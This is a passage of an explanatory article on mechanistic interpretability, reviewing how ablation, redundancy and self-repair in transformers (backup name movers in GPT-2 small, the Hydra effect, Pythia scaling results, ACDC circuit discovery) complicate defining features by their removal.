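# Redundancy and self-repair in neural networks as a problem for defining features by ablation

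## How removing a part is used to decide what a network computes

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network by its internal parts. Researchers study which variables the network computes between input and output, where it computes them, and what later parts do with them. They call such a variable a feature. A language model might compute whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, for example, and choose the verb to match. Researchers usually test whether a part of a network matters by ablation, which means removing the part, running the network again and checking whether the output has changed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe ablation as a standard tool. They note that researchers use it to infer a part's contribution when finding circuits (groups of parts that together carry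 out a task) and when evaluating unlearning (making a model lose some piece of knowledge). In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) thought that the damage caused by removing a part seemed a reasonable definition of its importance, although their own experiments then raised problems for that definition.

Redundancy, where two parts carry the same information, and self-repair, where later layers make up for a loss, complicate ablation. In either case, removing a part may leave the output unchanged, so a variable that the network was using will look unused. Whether this is a measurement error or an accurate result depends on what "using" a variable means, and researchers disagree about that.

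### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and the usual account of it goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working side by side, each of which brings in information from other positions in the text. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Write z for the stream, a for the output of the attention layer and m for the output of the MLP layer. Layer l then does the following:

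zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

After the last layer, the network normalises the stream by dividing it by a measure of its size, then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix called the unembedding. This produces the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Heads and MLP layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so the final stream is a sum of those outputs. If the normalising factor is held fixed, each logit is also a sum. Multiplying a single head's output by the unembedding therefore shows how much that head by itself raised or lowered the score of a given word. The same calculation works for a whole layer or a single neuron. A component is any part that one can intervene on separately, including a direction in activation space, which is a particular weighted combination of neurons.

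Experimenters also need a number to represent the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", this is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If a component only makes names more likely, it raises both logits and the increases cancel out. Probabilities are a worse measure because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

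### Information that is present and information that is used

An older way to study a network's internals leaves the network unchanged. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the activations at one place in the network. If the probe succeeds, those activations contain information about the property, but later parts of the network may not use it.

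*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show an extreme case of the gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses. It compares a language model that handles singular and plural correctly with a copy that is identical except for one extra neuron. The neuron takes the value −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe on that neuron would read gender perfectly, but the two models give identical outputs on every input because the neuron has no outgoing weights.

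The same thing happens in trained networks, though less neatly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, whose tokens are square patches of an image, to count between one and ten objects. They probed each layer for the count and overwrote the activations of chosen tokens with activations from an image containing a different number of objects. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the tokens covering an object with more than 90% accuracy, yet overwriting those tokens no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, probes did poorly, but overwriting the token of a single object could change the answer from 1 to 2.

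Huang and Chang conclude that the late object tokens are functionally inert. They may well be right, and in the last layer they almost have to be if the prediction is read from a separate summary token. But they overwrote only one or a few object tokens, at a depth where their own probes found the count in the background tokens too. The same null result would also occur if later layers read the count from other tokens. The experiment illustrates both the difference between presence and use and the difficulty of testing for use.

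Philosophers have tried to say what is needed beyond the presence of information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four things people may mean when they say that an internal state represents something: the state carries information, the information is relevant to the system's goals, its format is one that later stages could read, and later stages use it, in the sense that it has a causal effect on them. A state can have the first three properties without the last. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a test for use. A pattern of activations bears information about a property if a successful probe for that property exists. The system uses the information if the output would get worse when the information, as the later part of the network would decode it, was reduced and the activation was otherwise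 left unchanged.

Harding's proviso that an intervention leave everything else unchanged matters because one vector usually carries many properties. If an intervention meant to obscure a noun's number also disrupts information about the sentence's grammar, a drop in performance is weak evidence that the model uses number. The proviso guards against such false positives, but not against false negatives, where the model uses the information but its performance doesn't drop when that information is disrupted.

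These proposals all define a feature causally, as a variable for which altering it changes what the network does. Sutter and colleagues describe a feature as a node in a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities determine which others. The node has an input side, the rule that determines its value v from the input x, and an output side, the rule that determines the output from x and v together. The inert gender neuron has an input side but no output side. There is little to dispute in this definition, but it doesn't specify what value to put in the variable's place or what the rest of the network is allowed to do while the variable is altered.

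### What to put in a component's place

Removing a component from a running network means overwriting its output with something else, and there are three common choices. Zero ablation writes in zeros. Mean ablation writes in the component's average output over some set of inputs. Resample ablation writes in the output that the component produced on another input. (Less common variants add random noise to the input, or search for the constant that does the least harm to the model's performance.)

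Zero ablation is the simplest choice and the hardest to justify. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. If a neuron's activation stays near 5 and carries information in small deviations from that value, setting it to 0 gives later layers an input they may never have received in training. Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to their normal values, and they also remove less information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs, leaving whatever is constant.

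When experimenters replace a component's output with its output on another input, they can choose that input to control which information changes. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The run on the first prompt is the clean run, and the run on the second, which lacks the information of interest, is the corrupted run. Copying a component's output from the corrupted run into the clean one replaces what the component carries about the landmark but keeps the information that the sentence is in English and concerns a location. The result is noisy because it depends on which replacement the experimenter draws, so McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

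The three methods therefore remove different amounts of signal, and the experimenter cannot always control how much. Ahmad and colleagues place them on one scale, where 1 is the component's original signal, 0 is no signal for either answer, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale vary from prompt to prompt. Copying from a matched prompt with the opposite answer gives −1, so the rest of the network receives false information. The phrase "we removed the component" can describe any of these methods.

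### Total effect and direct effect

The causal definition also doesn't specify how to treat the rest of the network. When a head's output changes, every later component that reads the residual stream receives a different input and may respond. An experimenter can allow those responses or block them.

McGrath and colleagues state the two options in the notation of causal inference, where do(Z = z′) means forcing the variable Z to take the value z′ whatever its inputs would have made it. Let Y be the output, u the input to the network, and z the value that Z takes on u in the untouched network. The total effect of changing Z from z to z′ is

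TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

Everything after Z recomputes. An ordinary ablation measures this quantity. For the direct effect, let M stand for all the other internal variables and m(u) for the values they had in the untouched run:

DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes Z and holds everything else at its original value, so that the change can reach the output only by the direct route. Both effects are negative when the removal hurts performance. In a transformer, the direct effect on a logit is easy to calculate because the final residual stream is a sum. If the normalising factor is held fixed, the direct effect of deleting a head is minus the amount that the head added to the logit.

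The total effect of removing a component is often smaller than the direct effect, even though removal should also harm any later component that relied on it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word. Deleting it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later changes must have restored the other 0.3. They define self-repair as this difference, the total effect minus the direct effect, which here is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A more neutral word is compensation, which covers any later change that offsets a removal, whatever the cause and whether or not anything in the network exists for that purpose. The difference can also be negative for a helpful head, which means that later components needed its output and got worse without it.

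### Four small networks

Competing ways of deciding what a network uses are easiest to compare on networks whose computations are fully known. Each of the four networks considered here takes an input u, has two components A and B, and produces an output y. In all four, A copies the input, so A = u. The networks differ in what B computes and in how A and B combine. The table gives the output for u = 1. Removing a component means setting it to 0 and letting anything downstream of it respond.

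| Network | B | y | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | u | A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either-or | u | min(1, A + B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | max(0, u − A) | A + B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterweight | −0.7A | A + B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Zero is a reasonable replacement value here because both components are 0 in every network when the input u is 0, so zero ablation is the same as resample ablation from that input. If inputs of 0 and 1 were equally common, mean ablation would set A to 0.5, and the four outputs would be 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.15. Each change is half as large as with zero ablation, but the pattern is the same.

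In the sum network A and B carry the same information and their contributions add up. Removing either one costs 1, half the output.

The either-or network also computes u twice, but its output is capped at 1, and either component can reach that cap alone. Heimersheim and Nanda treat this case as an OR gate and note that corrupting one of its two inputs has no effect as long as the other is correct. Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes act at once and each would have been enough alone.

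The backup network gives the same outputs as the either-or network but computes them differently. With A in place, B = max(0, 1 − 1) = 0 and contributes nothing. When A is removed, B becomes max(0, 1 − 0) = 1 and supplies everything that was lost. Philosophers call this preemption, since A preempts B, which would otherwise have supplied the output. The network is modeled on a toy example by McGrath and colleagues, in which a second term stays at 0 while the first has its normal value and jumps to u as soon as the first changes. The version in the table replaces only the missing amount, so partially removing A does not make the output overshoot. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) introduces a method for finding real backups that compares the effect of removing a candidate while the primary components are present with the effect once they are gone. For B, these effects are 0 and −1 in both the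 backup network and the either-or network. Telling the two apart requires checking B's value in the intact network, which is 0 in the backup network and 1 in the either-or network.

In the counterweight network, a later component B cancels part of what an earlier component A contributes. Rushing and Nanda describe a case in which A adds x to a logit and B reads A and adds −0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. With x = 1, deleting A also silences B, so the output falls only from 0.3 to 0, a total effect of −0.3. The direct effect is measured by holding B at −0.7 while setting A to 0, which lowers the output from 0.3 to −0.7, a fall of 1. The difference of 0.7 is the compensation, and it arises because B stops opposing A, without any backup component becoming active. The name "counterweight" comes from Ahmad and colleagues, who use it for components of this kind in language models. Removing B raises the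 output by 0.7 and removing A lowers it by only 0.3, so by the size of the change B would seem to matter more, although the whole signal originates in A and B only cancels most of it.

In all four networks A carries u, and a probe would read it there without error. But removing A alone doesn't change the output of the either-or network or the backup network. Researchers commonly start exploring a model by removing one component at a time. In either of these two networks, they would find that removing A or B alone makes no difference, and would have no explanation for the output of 1.

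This worry extends beyond toy models. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many candidate features, and found in a preliminary check that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to. The paper attributes this to ablation understating a feature's role when several features contribute to the same behaviour, and it tested features by amplifying them instead. The check was informal, and a feature whose removal changes nothing may not have been tied to the behaviour after all. The ablation result alone cannot show which explanation is right. The general reason, given by Hu, Jiang and colleagues in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), is that the change observed after an intervention reflects both the targeted component and the response of the rest of the system. They cite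 an example from birdsong research. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, while permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit.

Component A in the backup network is the extreme case. With B held at 0, removing A drops the output from 1 to 0, so A's direct effect is as large as it could be. Its total effect is zero, because removing A leaves the output unchanged when B is free to respond. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component like this, with a high direct effect but a loss that the network fully repairs, is irrelevant or is important but compensated for.

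## What happened when heads and layers were removed from language models

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the first clear case of compensation in a language model while studying how a small model chooses between two names at the end of a sentence, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. To their surprise, the model still chose correctly after they removed the three attention heads that seemed to supply the answer. McGrath and colleagues then found something similar after removing whole layers from a much larger model, as did Rushing and Nanda after removing single heads from several models running on ordinary text.

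### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, John, occurs twice, so discarding any repeated name and outputting the remaining one gives the right answer. Wang and colleagues generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

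They removed heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but each with three different names. The average keeps the grammar but loses the identity of the names in the original sentence and the fact that one of them occurs twice.

They also introduced path patching to distinguish the heads that write the answer directly to the output from those that help other heads do so. They changed one head's output to its value on a three-name sentence, held all the other heads at their original values, and measured how much the logit difference changed. This is nearly the direct effect as defined above, except that the MLP layers' outputs can still change as a result.

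Only a few late heads moved the logit difference much. Changing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) lowered it sharply. These heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, copy what they attend to. From the last position in the sentence, they put on average 59% of their attention on the indirect object. When the researchers fed a name through one of them, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Changing 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads, called negative name movers, attend to names in the same way but lower their scores. Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge, which would limit its loss when a prediction is wrong.

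Working backwards from the name movers to the heads that influence them, they arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at each position which token came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Send a similar signal, using the output of the previous-token heads |
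| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over from the name movers when those are missing |

Most classes contained several heads with similar functions, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together to check whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching without those three heads, a different set of heads had the largest direct effects. They labelled as backups the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, an arbitrary cut-off.

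Of the eight heads, four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the subject. The negative name movers also opposed the answer less than before, and head 10.7 began to support it. The 5% figure therefore combines heads that contributed more with heads that subtracted less.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a new measurement of the same removal, using zero ablation and a single sentence template. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of about 11%. That is twice the percentage lost in the original experiment, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the experiments used different replacement values and sentences. In both cases the model kept most of its preference for the right name.

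In the new measurement, the eight backup heads together added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 once the name movers were removed. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond, so their response did reduce the loss. Unlike component B in the toy backup network, these heads were already contributing before the removal, and their original 0.57 was more than a fifth of the intact logit difference. Rushing and Nanda also found cases of the backups moving names on general text, so "backup" describes their role in this task and perhaps not a specialised job.

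Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. Training this way favors networks with backup components. They did not test the idea or know whether compensation occurred outside this one task.

### Whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues came to the subject while trying to automate ablation studies. They used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, more than fifty times the size of GPT-2 small. Their 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, and each stopped just before the fact. One example is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. On every prompt, they used resample ablation at the final position to remove each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn.

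McGrath and colleagues scored each layer's importance in two ways. The first score was the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token, which they read off with the unembedding. The second was the layer's total effect on the same logit, which they measured by ablation.

On most prompts and in most layers, the researchers found that the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect on the output. One would expect it to be at least as large, since a removal can also harm later layers. The two scores were also only weakly correlated except in the late layers, so ranking layers by what they write to the output would give a different order from ranking them by the effect of removing them.

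To explain the missing loss, they recalculated every layer's contribution after each removal. In their leading example, removing attention layer 18 left the contributions of most later attention layers almost exactly the same, but attention layer 20 contributed much more. Several MLP layers that had been lowering the top token's logit now lowered it less. They named the increase in a later attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones.

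They then measured the response on the whole set of prompts. For each removal they computed

compensation = Σ (contribution after the removal − contribution before it)

where the sum runs over all later layers. For each removed layer they fitted a straight line across the prompts, relating this compensation to the direct effect that had been lost. If the points lie close to the line, the network responds in a regular way, and the slope gives the fraction of the loss that comes back. A slope of 1 would mean full restoration.

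The fit was closest at attention layer 23, where the line accounted for 92% of the variance. The slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so on average the later layers did not restore the whole loss. For middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. The relation was weak at both ends of the network. Early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they act through the layers after them. The last layers have few or no layers after them that could respond.

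The name "Hydra effect" suggests that attention heads replace other attention heads, but this describes only part of the result. At layer 23, where the response was most regular, almost all of it came from MLP layers easing their opposition. (How later layers produce these responses is a separate question from how much they restore.)

The experiment also counted against the dropout explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and compensation still appeared. Dropout may have encouraged compensation in GPT-2, but it cannot be a necessary cause. It was unclear why the model seemed to be using parameters to protect against a kind of damage that would never occur in use. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself occasionally breaks components and so rewards robustness, but said they had not tested this.

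### Single heads on ordinary text

These two studies used narrow sets of prompts, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda thought smaller removals might give cleaner results, so they removed one attention head at a time. They tested models of several sizes from three families: GPT-2, Llama, and Pythia, a series of open models that share the same training data. They drew text from the Pile, the large general collection on which Pythia was trained, using a million tokens for most models. They used resample ablation, taking the replacement outputs from unrelated passages, and recorded the logit of the actual next token.

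Their measure is the difference between total and direct effect described earlier, which they write as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE(head)

Here Δlogit is the total effect on the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. We use the change because the replacement output may also have a direct effect, though it is usually close to zero. Suppose a head adds 0.8 to the correct token's logit, its replacement adds 0.1, and the logit falls by 0.3. Self-repair is then −0.3 − (−0.7) = 0.4, a little over half of the direct loss of 0.7. If the logit had risen by 0.1 instead, self-repair would be 0.8, and the model would have done better without the head.

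Most heads contribute noticeably to the right answer on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all tokens would reveal little. Rushing and Nanda therefore ranked the tokens separately for each head by the size of its direct effect and averaged over the top 2%. This makes it more likely that the repair they measured restored something the head actually does. However, their averages cover only cases where a head strongly favoured the correct token, and other parts of the model probably favoured it in those cases too.

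On those tokens, compensation occurred for many heads in the later layers of every model family tested. It was usually partial, so removing a head still did slight but noticeable harm. Some compensation occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which no attention or MLP layer follows, so part of it must come from the final normalisation.

The results were not as clean as hoped. For two heads in Pythia-410M that the model compensated for on average, the compensation ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the lost effect on others. For another head with a substantial direct effect, there was no clear relation between how much it contributed to a token's prediction and how much the prediction worsened when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda say that a rule such as "later layers restore 70% of every late head's direct effect" is plainly false. They also avoided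 giving a single percentage, because dividing by a direct effect that is often close to zero produces extreme values, and a few of these can dominate an average.

This seems to conflict with the close linear fit at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model, but the experiments differ in several ways. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, used only factual prompts, and followed the token that the model ranked highest. Even they found a close fit only at some depths. Rushing and Nanda concluded that compensation probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule. Ahmad and colleagues now dispute this conclusion, based on experiments that vary the strength of the removal.

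### How much comes back in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) returned to the indirect-object task to test whether the amount of compensation depends on model size. Pythia suits this question because all its models were trained on the same data in the same order. In each of six Pythia models, they silenced enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits. They then measured the loss that remained at the output on 2,000 new sentences. The last column below shows the part of the removed contribution that did not appear as a loss.

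| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The negative falls mean that the three smallest models preferred the right name slightly more strongly after ablation than before. Models with 2.8 billion parameters or more recovered less than half of the loss. The share recovered also depends on how much one removes. When Gupta and colleagues silenced the ten strongest retrieval heads in every model, which removed 1.3 to 3.7 logits, the share recovered was about 80% in the smallest model and 29% in the largest.

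There is only one trained model at each size, so some of the jump between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters could be an accident of training. But the trend was similar in a second family of models, OPT, where the researchers damaged the heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits. The share of the loss that reached the output was 41% in a model with 125 million parameters and 98% in one with 6.7 billion.

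Heads can respond to an ablation even when the restored share is low. In the 12-billion-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues identified the 34 heads whose responses accounted for most of the helpful change. Holding those heads at their original outputs made the loss about 0.3 logits worse.

Model size probably doesn't fully explain how much a model compensates. The Chinchilla model has about as many parameters as the second-largest Pythia model, yet its middle layers restored about 70% while Pythia restored 32%. The tasks and the removed components were different, which may be enough to explain the gap. None of these models has more than 12 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how much compensation to expect in the far larger models now in use.

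### Restored logits and restored features

All these experiments measure compensation at the output, by how much of a logit comes back after a removal. But a logit can recover even if the feature behind it does not. In the toy backup network, removing A produces a compensation of 1, and B then carries the input u in A's place. In the toy counterweight network, removing A still produces a compensation of 0.7, although no component carries u afterwards.

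Conversely, a network can restore a feature even when measured self-repair is zero. The duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small signal, at the position of the second "John", that the name has occurred before. A component can directly affect the next token only if it writes at the last position, so the direct effect of these heads is exactly zero. If one of these heads were removed and another head supplied the same signal in full, the output would not change. The total effect would also be zero, so measured self-repair would be 0 − 0 = 0.

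The search for backup name movers had the same limitation. Wang and colleagues identified these heads by their direct effect on the logits after the removal, so they could not have found a head that only restored a signal for other heads to use. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this as a strong limitation of their own work. They mention anecdotally, without measurements, that other components don't seem to compensate for previous-token and induction heads, whose output other heads use.

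McGrath and colleagues listed the restoration of features as an open question. After they removed an attention layer, most later attention layers contributed the same as before. This could be because those layers didn't use the removed layer's features, or because the layer that compensated supplied the same features again. The researchers thought that distinguishing these possibilities would take more detailed experiments with several removals at once.

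## The view that a variable counts only if removing it alone changes the output

The simplest rule for deciding what a network uses looks only at the total effect. A component counts if removing it, while everything after it is free to respond, changes the output by more than a threshold τ:

|TE| > τ

Almost any removal changes a real network's output slightly, so experimenters need a threshold for what counts as a change. They usually average the effect over many prompts before comparing it with the threshold. Under this rule, a component counts as unused if the network fully compensates for its loss, however much the component wrote to the output before it was removed.

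### Ablation as a standard of evidence

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) asked researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute. As an example, they graded several hypotheses about neurons that respond selectively to some feature of the input. The claim that such neurons are the foundation of network function is too vague to test. The claim that they exist is testable, but a network may contain them without depending on them. A better hypothesis predicts that removing them will lower the network's accuracy. This is the necessity rule, and they rated it only "average". Their strong hypothesis also compares removing single neurons with removing directions that run across many neurons, in case the network relies more on those. They already knew that redundancy could make removal experiments misleading. In earlier experiments, removing single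 neurons had suggested that selective neurons were no more important than others, while removing many together suggested that selectivity helped a little.

Their standard is still in use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal methods come closer to meeting it than other interpretability work does. But it argues that a refutable claim about why a model failed would need, among other things, interventions with predictable effects. Compensation that varies from one token to the next makes those effects hard to predict.

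Automated circuit discovery turned the threshold into an algorithm. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which treats a model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component to another. It starts from the whole graph G and works backwards from the output. At each edge it overwrites what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted run, and it deletes the edge for good if

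D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

Here H is the part of the graph that remains so far, and D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far H's predictions are from the full model's. One test task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which researchers had already found by hand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still preferred ACDC to a faster gradient-based method. At equal circuit sizes in models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 2–15% for the other method's.

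ACDC departs from the plain rule by testing each edge in a graph it has already pruned. If two edges carry the same information, it deletes the first one it tests and keeps the second, because the first is no longer there to replace it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, point out that such searches find only part of a redundant set, and that the part they find depends on the order of testing. Methods that estimate every edge's effect from gradients find none of the set.

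### Verdicts on the four networks

The table applies the plain rule to the four example networks with u = 1 and τ = 0.5. The last column shows which components keep their edge to the output under ACDC, using the distance between outputs in place of the KL divergence.

| Network | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Counts under the rule | Kept by ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1 | −1 | A and B | A and B |
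| Either-or | 0 | 0 | Neither | Whichever it tests second |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | Neither | A |
| Counterweight | −0.3 | +0.7 | B | A and B |

In the either-or and backup networks, neither A nor B counts at any threshold. In the counterweight network, the component that cancels the signal counts at a threshold of 0.5 and the source of the signal doesn't, but both count at 0.2.

Whether B counts also depends on whether an improvement qualifies as a change. If only removals that lower the output qualify, B never counts. Conmy and colleagues encountered this problem with the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. ACDC did not recover those heads when it optimised the logit difference, and with the KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

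ACDC keeps A in the backup network because it cuts one edge at a time. When it cuts A's edge to the output, B still receives A's normal value and stays at 0, so the output falls to 0. Cutting that edge is closer to measuring A's direct effect than to removing A. A search that deleted whole components would let B take over, and would keep whichever of the two it tested second.

### The case for the rule

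The rule's main attraction is that it measures the actual effect of an intervention. An engineer who wants to delete a head to reduce the compute a model needs has to know what the model will do without that head, and it helps if another head compensates. Mueller (2024), the rule's main critic, allows in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that looking only at effects on the output may be enough for people who edit or prune models.

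The argument works better for pruning than for editing. Mueller cites Hase and colleagues' finding that the places where causal tests locate a fact are not the best places to change it. Even for pruning, removing one component at a time shows only whether each single deletion is safe. In the either-or network, A and B are each safe to delete alone, but deleting both destroys the output. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, self-repair makes a component's importance depend on what else remains available. Anyone who prunes more than one component therefore has to test again after each cut, as ACDC does.

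Rushing and Nanda offer a different defence, for researchers who only want to find the circuit behind a behaviour. They need to sort components into important and unimportant ones, and don't need the exact effect of each. Importance is extremely heavy-tailed, with a few components mattering far more than the rest, and compensation is usually partial. Suppose one head contributes 2 logits, most others contribute less than 0.02, and the threshold for importance is 0.1. If later layers restore 70% of the large head's contribution, removing it still changes the output by 0.6 logits, well above the threshold.

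This seems right for the largest components, but those near the threshold can still be misclassified. With the same 70% repair, a head with an effect of 0.3 before repair would show only 0.09 and be excluded, while a head with an effect of 0.15 and no repair would be kept. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this, and add that repair can be complete or excessive on some narrow distributions of text. Circuit researchers often work on such distributions. Gupta and colleagues saw full repair on one of them in the three smallest Pythia models, and a heavy tail does not help when repair hides the whole effect.

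### Mueller's objection

Mueller criticises the theory of causation behind the rule. In its simplest form, which the philosopher David Hume stated in 1748 and David Lewis formalised in 1973, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The standard problem case is one in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so it seems that neither throw broke it.

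Such coincidences are rare in everyday life, but Mueller expects redundancy to be common in neural networks. A single layer contains many neurons that act at once, and some of them are likely to have similar effects. Engineers can also remove many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little loss of performance. In a smoother version of the either-or network, two neurons both excite a third whose response levels off. Either one brings the third close to its maximum, so removing just one hardly changes the third's response.

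The two neurons need not have the same function. Mueller imagines a question-answering model in which one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a component that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, the two may have nearly the same effect, so removing either one changes little. A researcher would then miss two different features, which is worse than missing a duplicate of one. Mueller proposes using more varied prompts and measures, since the neurons' effects should differ on some of them.

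Mueller says that in cases of preemption, ordinary ablation will find the primary component and miss only its backup. This is true only when the backup makes up for just part of the loss. In the toy backup network, removing A doesn't change the output, so the test misses A too. Wang and colleagues found the name movers in GPT-2 small by measuring nearly direct effects, and removing all three reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%.

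The theory also has difficulty with chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, a component in a network can shape an intermediate variable without having much effect on the output. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, where earlier researchers had traced how the model continues numbered lists. Their circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" that seemed to have no inputs. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's output. This search found earlier features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Mueller calls this only an anecdote, but those features had been absent from the circuit chosen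 by its effect on the output.

A defender of the rule might accept missing some components so that the search finishes in reasonable time. Mueller replies that the missed components may not be a random sample. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, removing components one at a time will systematically miss the more redundant kinds, and the resulting picture of the model will be biased as well as incomplete. The reply is good in principle, but Mueller doesn't identify a kind of feature that has been missed because of redundancy.

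One could also object that rocks and bottles are all-or-nothing cases, while effects in networks come in degrees, so a redundant component should still have some small effect. Mueller answers that small effects are hard to find when many components push a variable towards the same value. Researchers who apply a threshold to effect sizes also turn them back into a yes or a no.

Mueller then weakens the objection considerably by conceding that, as of 2024, nobody had shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The known cases, such as backup heads, involved preemption. When several components cause the same effect, their contributions often add up, as in the sum network, and then each has a measurable effect of its own.

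### What later work has found

Chen and colleagues have come closest to supplying the missing case. They studied GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and labelled some connections, or edges, as OR gates if they appeared important when restored to a corrupted run but not when cut from a clean run. Cutting a single OR edge had little effect on the model's predictions. The edges entering one gate almost always came from components with the same function, as one would expect if those components were interchangeable.

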